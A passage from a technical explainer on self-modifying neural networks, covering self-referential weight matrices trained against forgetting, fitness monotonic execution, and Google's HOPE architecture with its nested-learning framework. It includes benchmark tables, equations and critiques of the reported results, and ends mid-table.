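The loss extends to longer sequences by adding, after each new task, one test term for every task seen so far. Three tasks need six terms and five need fifteen.

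### What happens without that term

Irie and colleagues trained networks with and without the third term. Each task had five classes with 15 examples per class, so chance accuracy was again 20%. After learning Omniglot characters and then Mini-ImageNet photographs, the network trained without the term classified 22.9% of new Omniglot images correctly, down from 97.6% before it saw the photographs. The network trained with the term still classified 98.2% correctly. Both learned the photographs about equally well, with accuracies of 52.8% and 54.4%, so remembering the characters did not reduce accuracy on the new task.

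Remembering the first task was harder when the two tasks were similar. FC100 and Mini-ImageNet both contain color photographs of objects, and they share the same five output labels. After Mini-ImageNet, accuracy on FC100 fell from 53.8% to 46.2% with the old-task term and from 49.7% to 21.3% without it.

Irie and colleagues also tracked how forgetting arises during training by measuring the old-task loss in networks that were not trained to reduce it. In one run, the network first became able to learn Omniglot tasks, and its old-task loss on Omniglot fell too. After about 2,800 training steps it also became able to learn Mini-ImageNet tasks, and from then on its old-task loss on Omniglot rose. A loss that rewards only new learning does not favor rules that protect past learning, and Irie and colleagues suggest that gradient descent finds rules that ignore the past more easily.

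Theory suggests that more examples will not solve the problem. Li, Ding and Hu (2026), in *Understanding Generalization and Forgetting in In-Context Continual Learning*, analyzed a single layer of linear attention that reads several regression tasks in a row. In the simplest case, its predictions follow the average of all the tasks read so far. If the right answer is twice the input in the first task and minus twice the input in the second, the layer's prediction after both tends toward zero, however many examples it has read. The analysis assumes that the inputs of all tasks come from the same distribution, so a query contains no clue about which task it belongs to, whereas Omniglot characters and photographs are much easier to tell apart.

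### Benchmark results

Split-MNIST, a standard test of continual learning, divides the ten handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset into five tasks of two digits each. In the easier version, all tasks share two outputs, so guessing is right half the time. In the harder version, every digit has its own output. Irie and colleagues compared only methods that were not allowed to store old examples for reuse in training.

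| Method | Shared outputs | Separate outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 63.2% | 19.5% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 58.9% | 19.8% |
| Learning without forgetting | 71.0% | 24.2% |
| Online-aware meta-learning, tuned | 73.6% | 34.2% |
| Generative meta-continual learning | 63.8% | 79.0% |
| Self-referential network, two-task loss | 72.2% | Not applicable |
| Self-referential network, five-task loss | 84.5% | 84.3% |

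The 19.5% for plain gradient descent is about what a network would score if it classified only the last two digits it was trained on correctly. The self-referential network with the five-task loss did best in both versions, although training on all the digits together would give nearly 100%. Its additional training with the five-task loss was also on a related problem, the handwritten characters of Omniglot.

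People also influenced the result by choosing which network to test. Irie and colleagues saved several versions of the network during training and kept the one that did best on held-out MNIST images. When they chose with CIFAR-10 photographs instead, accuracy with shared outputs was only 75.2%, close to the 73.6% of online-aware meta-learning, which they had also tuned on MNIST. The learned rule needs no adjustment while it runs, but its lead depended on choosing it with images like those in the test.

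### Longer and unfamiliar sequences

Irie and colleagues also tested the networks on four tasks in a row, more than any network had seen in training. Each task had five classes, and the networks had to classify the digits 0 to 4, CIFAR-10 photographs, the digits 5 to 9 and Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The table shows accuracy on each task after the whole sequence.

| Task, in order | No old-task term | Two-task loss | Three-task loss |
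|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 | 24.6% | 64.3% | 78.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20.6% | 47.5% | 49.2% |
| Digits 5–9 | 38.5% | 32.7% | 45.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 36.1% | 31.2% | 30.1% |
| Average | 30.0% | 43.9% | 50.9% |

The old-task term clearly helps. The three-task network, which also trained on an additional dataset, retains earlier tasks best but does worst on the task it has just learned. Its accuracy on Fashion-MNIST drops from 59.2% when that is the only task to 30.1% when it comes fourth, while its accuracy on the first digits falls much less, from 89.7% to 78.9%. Part of the drop on Fashion-MNIST must come from the length of the sequence itself, because the network without the old-task term also drops, from 52.8% to 36.1%.

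Accuracy falls further as sequences grow. On two-class Omniglot tasks with shared outputs, where guessing would give 50%, the network trained with the five-task loss reached 92.3% over five tasks, 82.0% over ten and 67.6% over twenty. More examples per task can also lower accuracy. A network trained with five examples per class scored 74.6% on the harder version of Split-MNIST when given five, but 65.5% when given fifteen.

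A newer self-modifying network has a similar limit. *AutoHebb* (2026) describes training it on transitive inference, in which a learner sees how neighboring items in a ranking compare and must infer how more distant items compare. The network was trained on rankings of eight items. With 20 items, it still did better than two older meta-learning methods, but its accuracy on some inferences was no better than chance.

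Unfamiliar kinds of images are another difficulty. Irie and colleagues added self-referential layers to a large image model pretrained on ImageNet and tested the result on five two-class tasks in a row. It averaged 68.3% on tasks from CIFAR-100 and 61.5% on a sequence of five different datasets. Prompt-learning methods for the same kind of image model reach 81% to 88% on the full, harder versions of these tests. Some tasks were difficult even on their own, such as classifying photographs of house numbers, where the self-referential network reached only 66.1%.

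These limits matter because the outer loss no longer acts on the network after training. The network's protection against forgetting is then only a learned behavior, which works best on sequences like those in training. Researchers cannot yet tell from the weights how far this protection extends. Irie and colleagues found their network's learned rule very hard to interpret, as they would have had to follow 128 small matrices over time.

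### Why remove the outer optimizer?

Meta-learning automates the design of learning algorithms, but people still have to design the outer loop. Kirsch and Schmidhuber wanted to reduce this dependence on human design as far as possible. Replacing gradient descent with a standard evolutionary algorithm would not have been enough, because that algorithm would stay at the top of the system permanently and the system could never improve it, as Kirsch (2025) explains in the doctoral thesis *Automating AI Research*.

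Removing the outer optimizer also gives self-reference a clearer purpose. Kirsch and Schmidhuber note that when gradient descent sets the starting values, self-reference does not extend what a network can compute, because a large enough network with fixed weights can simulate a self-referential one in its memory. Without an outer optimizer, however, any weight the network cannot change keeps its random starting value forever, so the network needs to control all of its variables.

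This is possible only if the network uses the same numbers more than once, which Kirsch and Schmidhuber call variable sharing. A layer that connects 100 units to 100 others has 10,000 weights, so if 100 activations determine a change to every weight, each one must contribute to many changes. The outer product does this because each number in the key affects a whole column of the matrix, and each number in the value affects a whole row.

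The same holds for any network that updates all of its variables. If a network has four variables and each new value depends on two old ones, the updates need eight inputs, so at least one old value must be used more than once. Without sharing, each new value could depend on only one old value, and the network could never combine two pieces of information. The weight addresses of 1993 are another form of sharing, because the same few output units can address any weight.

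### Fitness monotonic execution, step by step

The method that replaces the outer optimizer is called fitness monotonic execution. It keeps a collection of candidate solutions, each a complete set of weights for the same self-referential network. A candidate's fitness is its average reward $R(\phi)/\Delta t$, where $\phi$ stands for the candidate, $R$ for the reward it has collected and $\Delta t$ for its lifetime. The fitter a candidate is, the more computing time it receives. The algorithm repeats three steps:

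1. Draw a candidate at random, with a higher probability for fitter ones.
2. Run it in the environment for a fixed number of steps, while it acts and rewrites its own weights.
3. Add the resulting weights to the collection as a new candidate.

In an invented example, candidates A, B and C have average rewards of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. If the chance of being drawn doubles with every additional 0.1 of reward, their relative chances are 1, 2 and 8, so C has a probability of 8/11, or about 73%.

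Suppose the algorithm draws C. While C runs, it changes its own weights, and the resulting candidate, D, has an average reward of 0.9. D joins the collection with a relative chance of 16. Next, the algorithm draws B, whose harmful changes to itself produce candidate E, with an average reward of 0.5.

| Candidate | Average reward | Chance at the start | After the first run | After the second run |
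|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| B | 0.6 | 18% | 7% | 7% |
| C | 0.8 | 73% | 30% | 29% |
| D, from C | 0.9 | – | 59% | 57% |
| E, from B | 0.5 | – | – | 4% |

The harmful change does little damage, because B is still in the collection and E rarely runs again. D will probably run next and modify itself again, using the weights that C's changes produced. If those changes also made D better at modifying itself, its descendants are likely to score well and receive more time. Selection can therefore favor a good method of self-modification without measuring it directly.

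Kirsch and Schmidhuber's experiments used three self-referential layers with 32 hidden units, and each run lasted 1,000 steps. To limit storage, they divided the current range of fitness into 100 equal buckets and kept the 100 most recent candidates in each. They drew from each bucket with a probability that rose exponentially with its fitness, with a base of $e^{20}$. If the exponent runs from 0 for the lowest bucket to 1 for the highest, the top bucket is about 485 million times as likely to be drawn as the bottom one.

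The collection starts with one randomly initialized network. Chance events in the environment and the network's random choice of actions create variety by leading to different self-modifications in different runs. Adding random inputs did not improve performance.

Schmidhuber had worked on a related idea, the success-story algorithm, since 1994. It is designed for a learner with a single life and no resets. It keeps a single line of development and, according to Kirsch, undoes self-modifications when average reward falls. Fitness monotonic execution keeps many lines of development, which makes it easier to run in parallel and may speed up exploration.

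### The bandit and control experiments

The first task was a two-armed bandit, in which one option always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. After about 40 rounds of self-modification and selection, Kirsch and Schmidhuber found a candidate that always chose the better arm. Hill climbing, which used the same selection procedure but replaced the self-modifications with random noise of a tuned size, solved the task just as well, so selection with random changes was enough for this task.

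Self-modification did help in the second task, Cartpole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. Over 1,000 rounds and five repetitions, the self-modifying candidates improved faster than those changed by random noise. The best policy balanced the pole for about 100 steps, which is modest because the standard versions of the task end at 200 or 500 steps.

Kirsch and Schmidhuber take the faster progress as a sign that selection had favored better ways of self-modification as well as better policies. A simpler explanation is that the network's changes may have been more useful than random noise from the beginning, because they depend on what it observes and follow the pattern of the delta rule. Kirsch and Schmidhuber do not report a test that could distinguish these explanations, such as applying an early and a late method of self-modification to the same policy and comparing how much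 each improves it.

The third experiment used the bandit again but swapped the good and bad arms at random intervals, so a successful network could not rely on a fixed preference and had to learn from its rewards while it ran. Networks that received their last reward as an input switched arms after a swap, and those without this input failed to adapt. This shows learning within a lifetime, but not that the networks became better at learning to learn. In the thesis, Kirsch labels the result "Learning to learn (to learn?)".

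### Has meta-optimization been eliminated?

Fitness monotonic execution removes the formula that people usually write to turn feedback into weight changes. It doesn't use an outer gradient to update candidates or a mutation rule to add noise to them. Kirsch and Schmidhuber therefore say that the method avoids explicit meta-optimization, though they concede that it may count as a minimal meta-optimizer, depending on the definition.

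An outer process still chooses among weights according to an external score. People chose the reward, the averaging over a lifetime, the length of each run and the rule that converts fitness into computing time. A candidate can rewrite every weight in its network, but it cannot change how the algorithm calculates its score or how much computing time it gets for that score. The architecture and the form of the delta rule are also fixed. The title's claim is therefore too strong, because the method eliminates a hand-written rule for changing weights but keeps a hand-written objective and selection rule.

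The choice of selection rule may determine whether better self-modification can evolve. *Arbitrary Order Meta-Learning with Simple Population-Based Evolution* (2023) proves that, in a simple setting, keeping several of the best candidates indirectly optimizes how they change, and how that in turn changes, while keeping only the single best does not. This is probably because a candidate that scores slightly lower now may produce better descendants, but only if it survives long enough. Kirsch and Schmidhuber's general method allows both options, since it includes the special case in which the best candidate receives all the computing time.

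Humans set the objective in both approaches, but the continual-learning loss shapes the network only during training, whereas the fitness score keeps selecting among candidates for as long as the algorithm runs. Selection can therefore reject harmful changes, but only if they lower the average reward, which has no separate term for old tasks. If the environment switched permanently to a new task, forgetting the old one would not lower a candidate's score, and selection could favor forgetting if it helped with the new task.

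Kirsch assumes a fixed reward from the environment and reports that the system settles on a fixed solution, as expected in such simple tasks. For the system to keep improving indefinitely, Kirsch expects that it will have to generate its own reward. Kirsch suggests rewarding progress in learning about the world, or the acquisition of computing resources, which the system would use to run and improve itself.

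## HOPE's fast memories, which generate their own training targets

HOPE's memories generate the target for each update to their own weights, while an ordinary training loop evaluates the network as a whole. These targets are narrower in scope than the reward Kirsch wants future systems to generate, which would evaluate their behavior over long periods. HOPE's design comes from nested learning, a general description of models and optimizers in which self-modification means moving weights from levels that update slowly to levels that update quickly.

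### Levels, and how they affect one another

Nested learning treats every part of a model as an associative memory, which is anything that learns to map keys to values. The keys and values may be tokens, gradients or whole passages of text. Behrouz and colleagues define each learning problem by its objective, the data it learns from and the parameters it may adjust. They write a step of gradient descent as a small optimization problem of its own:

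$$W_{t+1} = \arg\min_W \;\langle \nabla L(W_t; x_t),\, W\rangle + \frac{1}{2\eta}\lVert W - W_t\rVert^2$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding the products. The first term favors weights in the direction opposite the gradient, and the second penalizes distance from the current weights. Setting the derivative with respect to $W$ to zero gives the usual gradient descent step, $W_t - \eta\nabla L$, but the new form separates two choices that a designer could make differently.

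Components that change more often belong to faster levels. A component's update frequency is its number of updates per unit of time, where one unit is one update on one data point. For example, when a linear transformer trains on one sequence of 1,000 tokens at a time, its fast matrix changes 1,000 times for every change to the projections that produce keys and values. If two components change equally often, but one needs the other's new state to compute its own, the other counts as faster. After training, an ordinary transformer has only the two extreme frequencies. Behrouz and colleagues assign an infinite frequency to its attention layers, because these layers compute their output from the whole context for every token, and a frequency of zero to its feedforward blocks.

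"Nested Learning" uses this ordering to argue that architectures differ less than they seem to. For example, a feedforward layer with a single matrix multiplies its input by a trained matrix. A linear attention layer does the same if the outer loop has learned its initial matrix, but it also changes that matrix with every token. In nested learning, the attention layer is therefore a feedforward layer with one more level.

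Levels can influence one another in several ways. One level's output may depend on another's state, as when a query from slow weights reads a fast matrix. Two levels may share a gradient, so that backpropagation runs through both even though they update at different rates. A slow level may set the initial state of a fast one, as in the meta-learning of Finn and colleagues. One level may also generate another's weights or data. For instance, a network produces the gradients that its optimizer learns from.

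### Momentum as a second level

Many networks train with momentum, which keeps a decaying sum of recent gradients and moves the weights by that sum:

$$m_{t+1} = \alpha\, m_t - \eta\,\nabla L(W_t), \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t + m_{t+1}$$

Suppose a weight starts at 1, with $\alpha = 0.9$ and $\eta = 0.1$, and the first two gradients are 4 and 2. The first step sets $m$ to −0.4 and the weight to 0.6. The second sets $m$ to $-0.36 - 0.2 = -0.56$ and the weight to 0.04. Plain gradient descent would have moved the weight by only 0.2 in the second step, to 0.4.

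Behrouz and colleagues read the formula for $m$ as the update rule of a learner inside the learner, whose parameters are the entries of $m$ and whose data are the gradients. Its objective is $\langle m, \nabla L(W_t)\rangle$, which falls as $m$ points more strongly against the gradient. The derivative of this objective with respect to $m$ is $\nabla L(W_t)$, so one step of gradient descent gives $m_t - \eta\nabla L(W_t)$. The factor $\alpha$ corresponds to a penalty on large values of $m$. The weights and the momentum change equally often, but the momentum is at the faster level because each weight update uses the new momentum.

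"Two-level" is a loose term here. Behrouz and colleagues point out that it describes the procedure, whereas classical multi-level optimization arranges the problems themselves in a hierarchy. The momentum takes one step on each new objective and never solves any of them. Without the penalty, no solution would exist, because $\langle m, \nabla L\rangle$ can decrease without bound as $m$ grows. A participant in *Introducing Nested Learning*, a thread on the Thousand Brains Project forum, called the work a mathematical reframing. That is a fair description for momentum, because the optimizer computes exactly what it did before.

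With $\alpha = 0.9$, about half of the momentum's weight falls on the last seven gradients and 99% on the last 44, so the momentum soon retains little information about directions that mattered for an earlier task. The reframing suggests a different rule. Behrouz and colleagues replace the inner product in the momentum's objective with a squared error, so that each update corrects what the momentum already stores, as in the delta rule. The same replacement for ordinary weights gives what they call delta gradient descent.

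For a layer $W$ with input $k$, let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Plain gradient descent writes $-\eta\, g k^{\top}$. Delta gradient descent instead treats $-g$ as the value that the layer should return at $k$, and writes the difference between that value and what the layer returns now:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\,(W_{t-1}k + g)\,k^{\top} = W_{t-1}\big(I - \eta\, k k^{\top}\big) - \eta\, g k^{\top}$$

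The additional term removes part of what the layer stored at $k$ before the new write. Behrouz and colleagues expect this to help with text, where neighboring tokens are closely related.

*Nested Learning* also calls backpropagation self-referential, because the error that a layer stores for an input depends on the layer's current weights. By that definition, nearly every trained network would be self-referential. But HOPE's memories compute their own targets for the error, whereas in ordinary supervised training the targets come from the data.

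### Three steps to a self-modifying memory

HOPE is a variant of Titans, an earlier architecture whose memory learns as it processes its input and gives priority to surprising inputs. In this type of memory, fixed matrices turn each token $x_t$ into a key, a value, a query, a learning rate and a forgetting factor, and only the stored content changes. In the first layer, the same word in the same position therefore always gets the same key. Behrouz and colleagues see this as a weakness for words whose meaning depends on context. The problem is smaller in deeper layers, where the inputs already combine several words, but the researchers argue that a model should not have to rely on depth to reduce it.

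The second step replaces the fixed matrices with memories that update while the model reads. One memory produces the keys, another the values, and others the learning rate and forgetting factor. They are all trained on the same target, the value $v_t$, even though storing content and setting the learning rate are different jobs. Behrouz and colleagues consider this shared target suboptimal and do not yet count the design as self-modifying.

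In the third step, every memory computes its own target. The current memories first turn the token into the quantities needed for a write:

$$k_t = M^{k}_{t-1}(x_t), \quad v_t = M^{v}_{t-1}(x_t), \quad \eta_t = M^{\eta}_{t-1}(x_t), \quad \alpha_t = M^{\alpha}_{t-1}(x_t)$$

Each memory $M^i$, including the memory $M^{\text{mem}}$ that stores content, then processes the value to obtain a self-generated target, and takes a step of delta gradient descent with forgetting:

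$$\hat v^{\,i}_t = M^{i}_{t-1}(v_t)$$

$$M^{i}_t = M^{i}_{t-1}\big(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) - \eta_t\,\nabla L\big(M^{i}_{t-1};\, k_t,\, \hat v^{\,i}_t\big)$$

The output is $y_t = M^{\text{mem}}_{t-1}(q_t)$, where $q_t$ is the query. The loss $L$ is the squared error between what the memory returns at the key and its target. If the memory is a matrix, the gradient is an outer product, as in the delta rule, and the update becomes

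$$M^{i}_t = M^{i}_{t-1}\big(\alpha_t I - \eta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big) - \eta_t\big(M^{i}_{t-1}k_t - \hat v^{\,i}_t\big)k_t^{\top}$$

HOPE's memories are small two-layer networks of the form $M(x) = x + W_1\,\sigma(W_2 x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. *VisionHOPE* uses matrices instead because, as it notes, Behrouz and colleagues derive the explicit squared-error update only for matrices.

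### A worked write, and a comparison with the 2022 matrix

In a simple example, every memory is a single number and the input is 1. The content memory holds 0.5, the key memory 1 and the value memory 3, so the key is 1 and the value is 3. To keep the example short, the learning rate is fixed at 0.2 and the forgetting factor at 1 (no forgetting). Each memory returns its own number when given the key, and its target is what it returns when given the value, which is three times that number.

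| Memory | Before | Self-generated target | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Key | 1 | 3 | 1.2 |
| Value | 3 | 9 | 3.6 |

For the content memory, the calculation is $0.5 \times 0.8 - 0.2 \times (0.5 - 1.5) = 0.6$. The same input would now produce a key of 1.2 (before HOPE scales it to length 1) and a value of 3.6, so the next write will differ from this one. All three memories have grown by 20%. Self-reinforcing growth like this can make the weights diverge, a problem that *VisionHOPE* had to solve for images.

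The equal growth is no coincidence. For matrix memories, the target is $M^{i}_{t-1}v_t$, and substituting it into the update gives

$$M^{i}_t = M^{i}_{t-1}\Big(\alpha_t I + \eta_t\,(v_t - 2k_t)\,k_t^{\top}\Big)$$

The bracket contains nothing specific to memory $i$, so a given token multiplies every memory by the same matrix. The self-referential weight matrix of 2022 has nearly the same update rule, with the bracket $I + \sigma(\beta_t)\,(\phi(q_t) - \phi(k_t))\,\phi(k_t)^{\top}$. HOPE's value corresponds to the older network's query, since it is the input a memory uses to retrieve what it will write. Stacked vertically, HOPE's matrix memories would form a self-referential weight matrix with a forgetting factor, a second subtraction of the stored content and a separate query for reading. Behrouz and colleagues name the work of Schmidhuber and of Irie and colleagues as their inspiration.

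The shared bracket prevents matrix memories from taking arbitrary values, as it did with the 2022 matrix. HOPE's two-layer memories do not have this limit, and its content memory updates on a different schedule from the others.

### Writing in chunks

As in the self-referential weight matrix, each key depends on the previous write, which would make training slow. HOPE therefore splits the text into chunks and keeps a copy of each memory from the start of the chunk. It uses these copies to compute the keys, values, rates, targets and gradients for the whole chunk in parallel. It then combines the writes in order and uses the resulting memories as the copies for the next chunk.

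With chunks of four tokens, for example, tokens 5 to 8 all use the memories from after token 4. For a matrix memory, the error in the write for token 7 is $M_4 k_7 - \hat v_7, although the write updates $M_6$. Reads also use the memories from the end of the previous chunk, so a token cannot retrieve what the network wrote earlier in the same chunk.

Training in chunks is faster, but the network modifies itself less often. Within a chunk, the same input to a memory produces the same key, as in DeltaNet. If a text has 2,048 tokens and the chunks have 512, the network can change how it produces keys only three times before the text ends. HOPE uses one chunk size for the content memory and another for all the other fast memories, so what it stores and how it learns can change at different rates.

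### What remains fixed

The outer loop trains each memory's initial state to improve next-token prediction. After training, the initial states and the formulas for the squared error and the update are fixed. The memories can change the numbers that go into a write, but not the loss or the form of the update.

The fixed loss barely constrains what the memories store. It compares what a memory returns for the key with what the same memory returned for the value. If the key and value were equal, the error would be zero whatever the memory contained. The inner objective therefore doesn't distinguish useful content from useless content, so the outer loop has to find initial states that make the writes useful.

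The update does not fully minimize the squared error either. With a constant target $\hat v$, a key of length 1, no forgetting and a learning rate of 0.2, each write changes the response $r$ at the key to $0.6r + 0.2\hat v$, so the response settles at half the target. This happens because delta gradient descent subtracts the stored value twice, once through the gradient and once through its additional term. In effect, the rule minimizes the squared error plus an equally weighted penalty on the squared size of the response.

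It is unclear whether the query projection is fixed. Behrouz and colleagues write that $q_t = W_q x_t$ is the only projection that does not adapt, but their update equations include a query memory among the memories that change. Their experiments also compare the full model with a version whose query projection is fixed, which makes sense only if the full model's is adaptive. In the shorter conference version, they warn that cuts for length may have caused inconsistencies and refer readers to the longer text, but this contradiction is in the longer text.

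In Google's announcement, *Introducing Nested Learning*, Behrouz and Mirrokni (2025) call HOPE a proof of concept with "infinite, looped learning levels". The number of levels is finite by the framework's definition, since each level is a group of components with its own update frequency. The phrase describes the loop in which every write can affect how the network makes later writes.

### Language modeling

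HOPE feeds the output of these memories into a chain of slower ones, called the continuum memory system. Behrouz and colleagues trained the whole architecture from scratch at two sizes, 760 million parameters on 30 billion tokens and 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. They trained the competing models at the same sizes, on the same mixture of educational web pages and long documents, and tuned the learning rate for each.

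Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about the next token. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. The table shows results for the larger models on Wikitext, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and LAMBADA, which tests prediction of the last word of a passage. The accuracy is an average over eight tasks, most of which test common-sense reasoning.

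| Model, 1.3 billion parameters | Wikitext perplexity | LAMBADA perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 18.62 | 17.10 | 51.4% |
| Transformer | 17.92 | 17.73 | 53.4% |
| Samba, a hybrid with attention | 16.15 | 13.21 | 54.5% |
| Titans | 15.60 | 11.41 | 56.8% |
| HOPE | 14.39 | 10.08 | 58.0% |

On Wikitext, HOPE gave the correct token a geometric mean probability of 6.9%, compared with 6.4% for Titans and 5.6% for the transformer. It had the highest accuracy on every task except BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, where Samba did better. At the smaller size, HOPE also had the lowest Wikitext perplexity, at 18.68, compared with 20.08 for Titans and 24.18 for the transformer.

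The ranking is the same at both sizes, but the tables do not report the variation between training runs. HOPE differs from Titans in having adaptive projections, self-generated targets, delta gradient descent and the slower memories, so the comparison cannot show which of these produced the gain.

### Recall, where transformers still lead

Like a linear transformer, HOPE compresses what it reads into memories of constant size. Tasks that require recalling exact details test this compression. In the table, SWDE and FDA require extracting facts from web pages and regulatory documents, and the other four tasks are question answering.

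| Task | Transformer | Titans | HOPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWDE | 71.4 | 60.8 | 65.9 |
| FDA | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |
| SQuAD | 39.4 | 31.8 | 33.0 |
| TQA | 59.1 | 57.5 | 57.7 |
| DROP | 23.9 | 22.0 | 22.8 |
| Natural Questions | 22.0 | 20.3 | 21.2 |

On average, HOPE closes about a quarter of the gap between Titans and transformers, although Behrouz and colleagues write that it closes the gap. On FDA, it is still 25 points behind transformers.

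In needle-in-a-haystack tests, the model has to find a small piece of information in a long text. With one passkey hidden in 16,000 tokens, HOPE and Titans both found it every time, so this test does not show a difference between the two memory architectures. The transformer found it in 79.8% of cases. A compressed memory can keep one striking item but has difficulty keeping many similar items apart. When the text contained many keys and the model had to retrieve the right one, HOPE reached 14.8%, Titans 8.2% and the transformer 61.4%.

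HOPE did better than the transformer on MAD, a set of five small artificial tasks. Both scored 100% on exact recall, and HOPE scored higher on the other four, including recall from inexact cues (52.1% against 47.9%). The recall tasks evidently do not capture what makes retrieval from real documents difficult for HOPE.

### Formal languages

The strongest evidence of a qualitative difference comes from formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. In one task, parity, the network has to track whether a string contains an even or odd number of ones. Changing any symbol reverses the answer, so the network has to update a running state at every step.

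On parity, DeltaNet scored 98.2% with shorter strings and 10.1% with longer ones, while the transformer scored 46.4% and 0%. Both scored 0% on two other languages, repetitions of *aa* and repetitions of *abab*. HOPE, the self-referential weight matrix and the LSTM scored 100% on all three languages at both lengths. Every architecture tested scored 100% on three further languages that require counting.

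The LSTM solves these tasks with fixed weights, so self-reference is sufficient for them but not necessary. In all three successful networks, each new state depends nonlinearly on the previous one. According to Behrouz and colleagues, HOPE's advantage is that it can also be trained in parallel, unlike the other two. There is a trade-off between these two properties, however, because longer chunks speed up training but make self-modification less frequent.

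### Which parts matter

To measure the contribution of each component, Behrouz and colleagues removed or fixed one at a time:

| Version | Perplexity | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full HOPE | 12.24 | 58.1% |
| Plain instead of delta gradient descent | 13.41 | 56.5% |
| No momentum | 13.58 | 56.9% |
| No forgetting | 13.71 | 57.2% |
| No slower memories | 13.04 | 57.3% |
| Fixed key projection | 13.77 | 56.9% |
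| Fixed value projection | 13.90 | 55.1% |
| Fixed query projection | 12.19 | 57.4% |

These perplexities are averages over language-modeling tests, so they are not comparable with the Wikitext figure of 14.39. The 12.24 figure equals the mean of HOPE's results on Wikitext and LAMBADA at 1.3 billion parameters.

Holding the value projection fixed hurt perplexity and accuracy the most, and holding the key projection fixed hurt perplexity the second most. These results are the best evidence that a language model benefits from changing how it writes to its memory. Holding the query projection fixed slightly improved perplexity but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, so for queries, only the accuracy result supports the paper's remark that every component contributes.

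The same average for Titans is 13.5. HOPE with a fixed key or value projection is therefore worse than Titans, even though it keeps most of HOPE's other additions. The perplexity increases from the six harmful changes add up to about 8 points, but HOPE and Titans differ by only 1.3. The components evidently depend on one another, and removing one may disrupt a model designed around it. The figures measure how much HOPE relies on each part, which may be considerably more than the part would add to another model.

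The comparison also leaves out the second step of the design, in which the projections still adapt but all the memories share one target. Only a test against that version would show what the self-generated targets contribute. Adaptive keys and values could account for most of the benefit seen in HOPE's results.

### Independent reproductions

Rebuilding HOPE from the paper requires resolving several inconsistencies besides the contradiction about queries. The ablation removes a momentum term that the published equations for the memories do not contain. The formula for chunks uses an index that points to the end of the current chunk, which the network has not yet reached. *VisionHOPE* uses the start of the chunk instead, as the paper's prose describes. In an alternative update based on the inner product, the paper subtracts the target, but its stated objective requires adding it.

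Independent programmers have rebuilt the architecture at small scale. In *HOPE*, smallhours19 reports that no official code or weights exist and describes a version with 30.6 million parameters, about one fortieth the size of the larger Google model. It reads raw bytes and was trained on 300 million of them in about seven hours on one graphics card. Its prediction error on new text is 1.721 bits per byte. In a test of finding hidden information, with 40 trials, the advantage over a control was 2.59 bits per byte at a distance of about 1,000 bytes and 2.10 at 6,600 bytes.

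This version includes both the self-generated targets and the slower memories, and in a test its parallel computation matched the sequential one almost exactly. The reproduction therefore shows that a small network of this kind can train and remember. The published summary gives no results for a transformer or for Titans, so it can't be used to judge the claim that HOPE performs better. smallhours19 also had to stabilize the training with techniques that Behrouz and colleagues do not mention.

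A second project, kmccleary3301's *Nested Learning Reproduction*, checks individual mechanisms with software tests and is explicitly not meant to match the paper's results at full scale. Its pilot run uses 3 billion tokens and takes about 52 hours on one graphics card. By default, the query projection is fixed and the training gradient does not pass through the model's writes as it reads. The outer loop therefore cannot trace how an early write affects later errors, whereas it could in the self-referential weight matrix. An experimental mode allows gradients through these writes on a single machine.

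A third version, *hope nano*, has about 44 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. It computes its forgetting and writing rates directly from the input, so it leaves out part of the self-modification. None of these projects tests HOPE's advantage over Titans at close to 1.3 billion parameters, so the evidence for that result still comes from experiments by Behrouz and colleagues.

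## HOPE's slower memories, updated at several frequencies

HOPE's self-modifying memories have an elaborate update rule but little capacity. Behrouz and colleagues pair them with the continuum memory system (CMS), a chain of larger blocks with a simple update rule. These blocks replace a transformer's feedforward layers, which store what the model learned in pretraining. In HOPE, the blocks keep changing as the model reads, each on its own schedule.

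### A chain of blocks and its schedule

Each block is a feedforward network (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) that processes the output of the block before it:

$$y_t = \text{MLP}^{(f_k)}\big(\text{MLP}^{(f_{k-1})}(\cdots\,\text{MLP}^{(f_1)}(x_t))\big)$$

Here $x_t$ is the vector that arrives from the self-modifying memories for token $t$, and $f_\ell$ is the update frequency of block $\ell$. The block's chunk size $C^{(\ell)}$ is the number of tokens between two updates. The block adds up its gradients over a chunk and changes its weights $\theta^{(\ell)}$ only at the end:

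$$\theta^{(\ell)}_{i+1} = \theta^{(\ell)}_i - \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_{t=i-C^{(\ell)}+1}^{i} \eta^{(\ell)}_t\, \nabla L(\theta^{(\ell)}_t; x_t) & \text{if } i \text{ is a multiple of } C^{(\ell)} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

(The published sum starts one token earlier and so counts the token at each boundary twice, which is probably a mistake.) Because the block's weights stay the same within a chunk, every update is an ordinary step of gradient descent on a batch of consecutive tokens. Unlike in normal training, each block has a different batch length, and the updates continue while the model is in use. An ordinary transformer is the special case with one block and a frequency of zero.

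Suppose a text has 8,192 tokens and three blocks have chunks of 512, 2,048 and 8,192 tokens:

| Block | Chunk size | Updates after token | Number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 512 | 512, 1,024, 1,536 and so on to 8,192 | 16 |
| Middle | 2,048 | 2,048, 4,096, 6,144, 8,192 | 4 |
| Slow | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1 |

At 12 of the 16 update times, only the fast block changes. After token 8,192, all three blocks change at once. The slow block processes the whole text with its initial weights, so what it learns from this text can only affect later text. Behrouz and colleagues argue that the system is efficient because few weights change at any time and because chunks allow parallel computation, as in the fast memories.

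A simple example shows what each block retains. Suppose the first 2,048 tokens are about one topic, for which the best weight is 1, and the other 6,144 are about another, for which it is −1. Suppose also that each block is a single, separate weight that starts at 0, and that each update moves it halfway to the average best weight for its chunk.

| Block | Weight after token 2,048 | Weight after token 8,192 |
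|---|---|---|
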